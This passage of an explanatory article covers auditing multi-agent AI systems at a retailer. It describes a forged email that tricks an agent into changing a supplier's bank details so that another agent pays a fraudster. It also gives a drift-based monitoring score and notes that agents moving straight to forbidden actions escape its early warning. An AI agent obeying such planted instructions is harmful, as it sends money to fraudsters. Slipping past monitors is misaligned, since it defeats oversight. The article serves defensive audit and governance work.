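Other failures arise only when agents are combined. Suppose the retailer has one agent that updates suppliers' bank details and another that pays approved invoices. A fraudster could send a forged email that tricks the first agent into changing a supplier's account number, and would then receive that supplier's payments, even though both agents stayed within their authority. To find this weakness, the auditor has to test the whole process, from the email to the payment. For this reason, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also want companies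 to map which agents share data, tools or a model, and which can delegate work to others.

They also propose a score for detecting changes in what a group of agents does:

**M₂ = 1 − D ÷ ln 2**

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ, used here to compare the agents' current mix of actions with the expected mix. The score is 1 when the two mixes are identical and 0 when they share no actions. If refunds rise from 20% to 40% of all actions, the score falls only to about 0.97, so a company needs to know how much the score varies in normal weeks before choosing an alarm level.

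In a second simulation, the score gave a median warning of 65 steps before forbidden actions reached 10% of the total, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. The comparison favoured the score because the researchers made the mix of permitted actions change for 70 steps before forbidden ones became more common. An agent that went straight to forbidden actions would give no such early sign. Neither simulation used language models, and the paper presents both as illustrations, not as estimates of what would happen at a real bank.

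### A one-page report for the board

Directors don't need every audit result, so the retailer's board could receive a quarterly page with five measures. Internal auditors should supply the figures, because the team that runs the agents has a reason to make them look good. The board should agree on the thresholds before it sees any results.

| Measure | This quarter | Threshold | Action at the threshold |
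|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted agents that can make payments or read customer data | 0 | 1 | Managers suspend the agent that day and explain how it got access |
| Forbidden test actions that succeeded | 0 of 60 | 1 | Agents lose the tool concerned until it passes a repeat test |
| Time to stop every agent in a drill | 12 minutes | More than 5 minutes | Managers fix the cause and repeat the drill within 30 days |
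| Faults in 2,995 random actions | 1 | 1 | Managers explain the fault, and no agent gets more authority until a new sample is clean |
| Refunds, credits and discounts from all agents, as a share of sales | 2.6% | 3% | Staff approve every further payout until managers have explained the rise |

Two measures have reached their thresholds, so the directors should ask why the drill took 12 minutes and what caused the fault in the sample. At the agents' average pace, stopping them within five minutes would limit the loss from wrongful $200 refunds to about $28,000. A board that cannot accept that loss should choose a shorter time or a lower cap. The threshold for sampled faults will sometimes be reached by chance, so reaching it leads to an investigation rather than a shutdown.

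The minutes should record what the board decided about each breach and when managers must report back, because a shareholder could use a breach with no recorded response to argue that the directors ignored a red flag.
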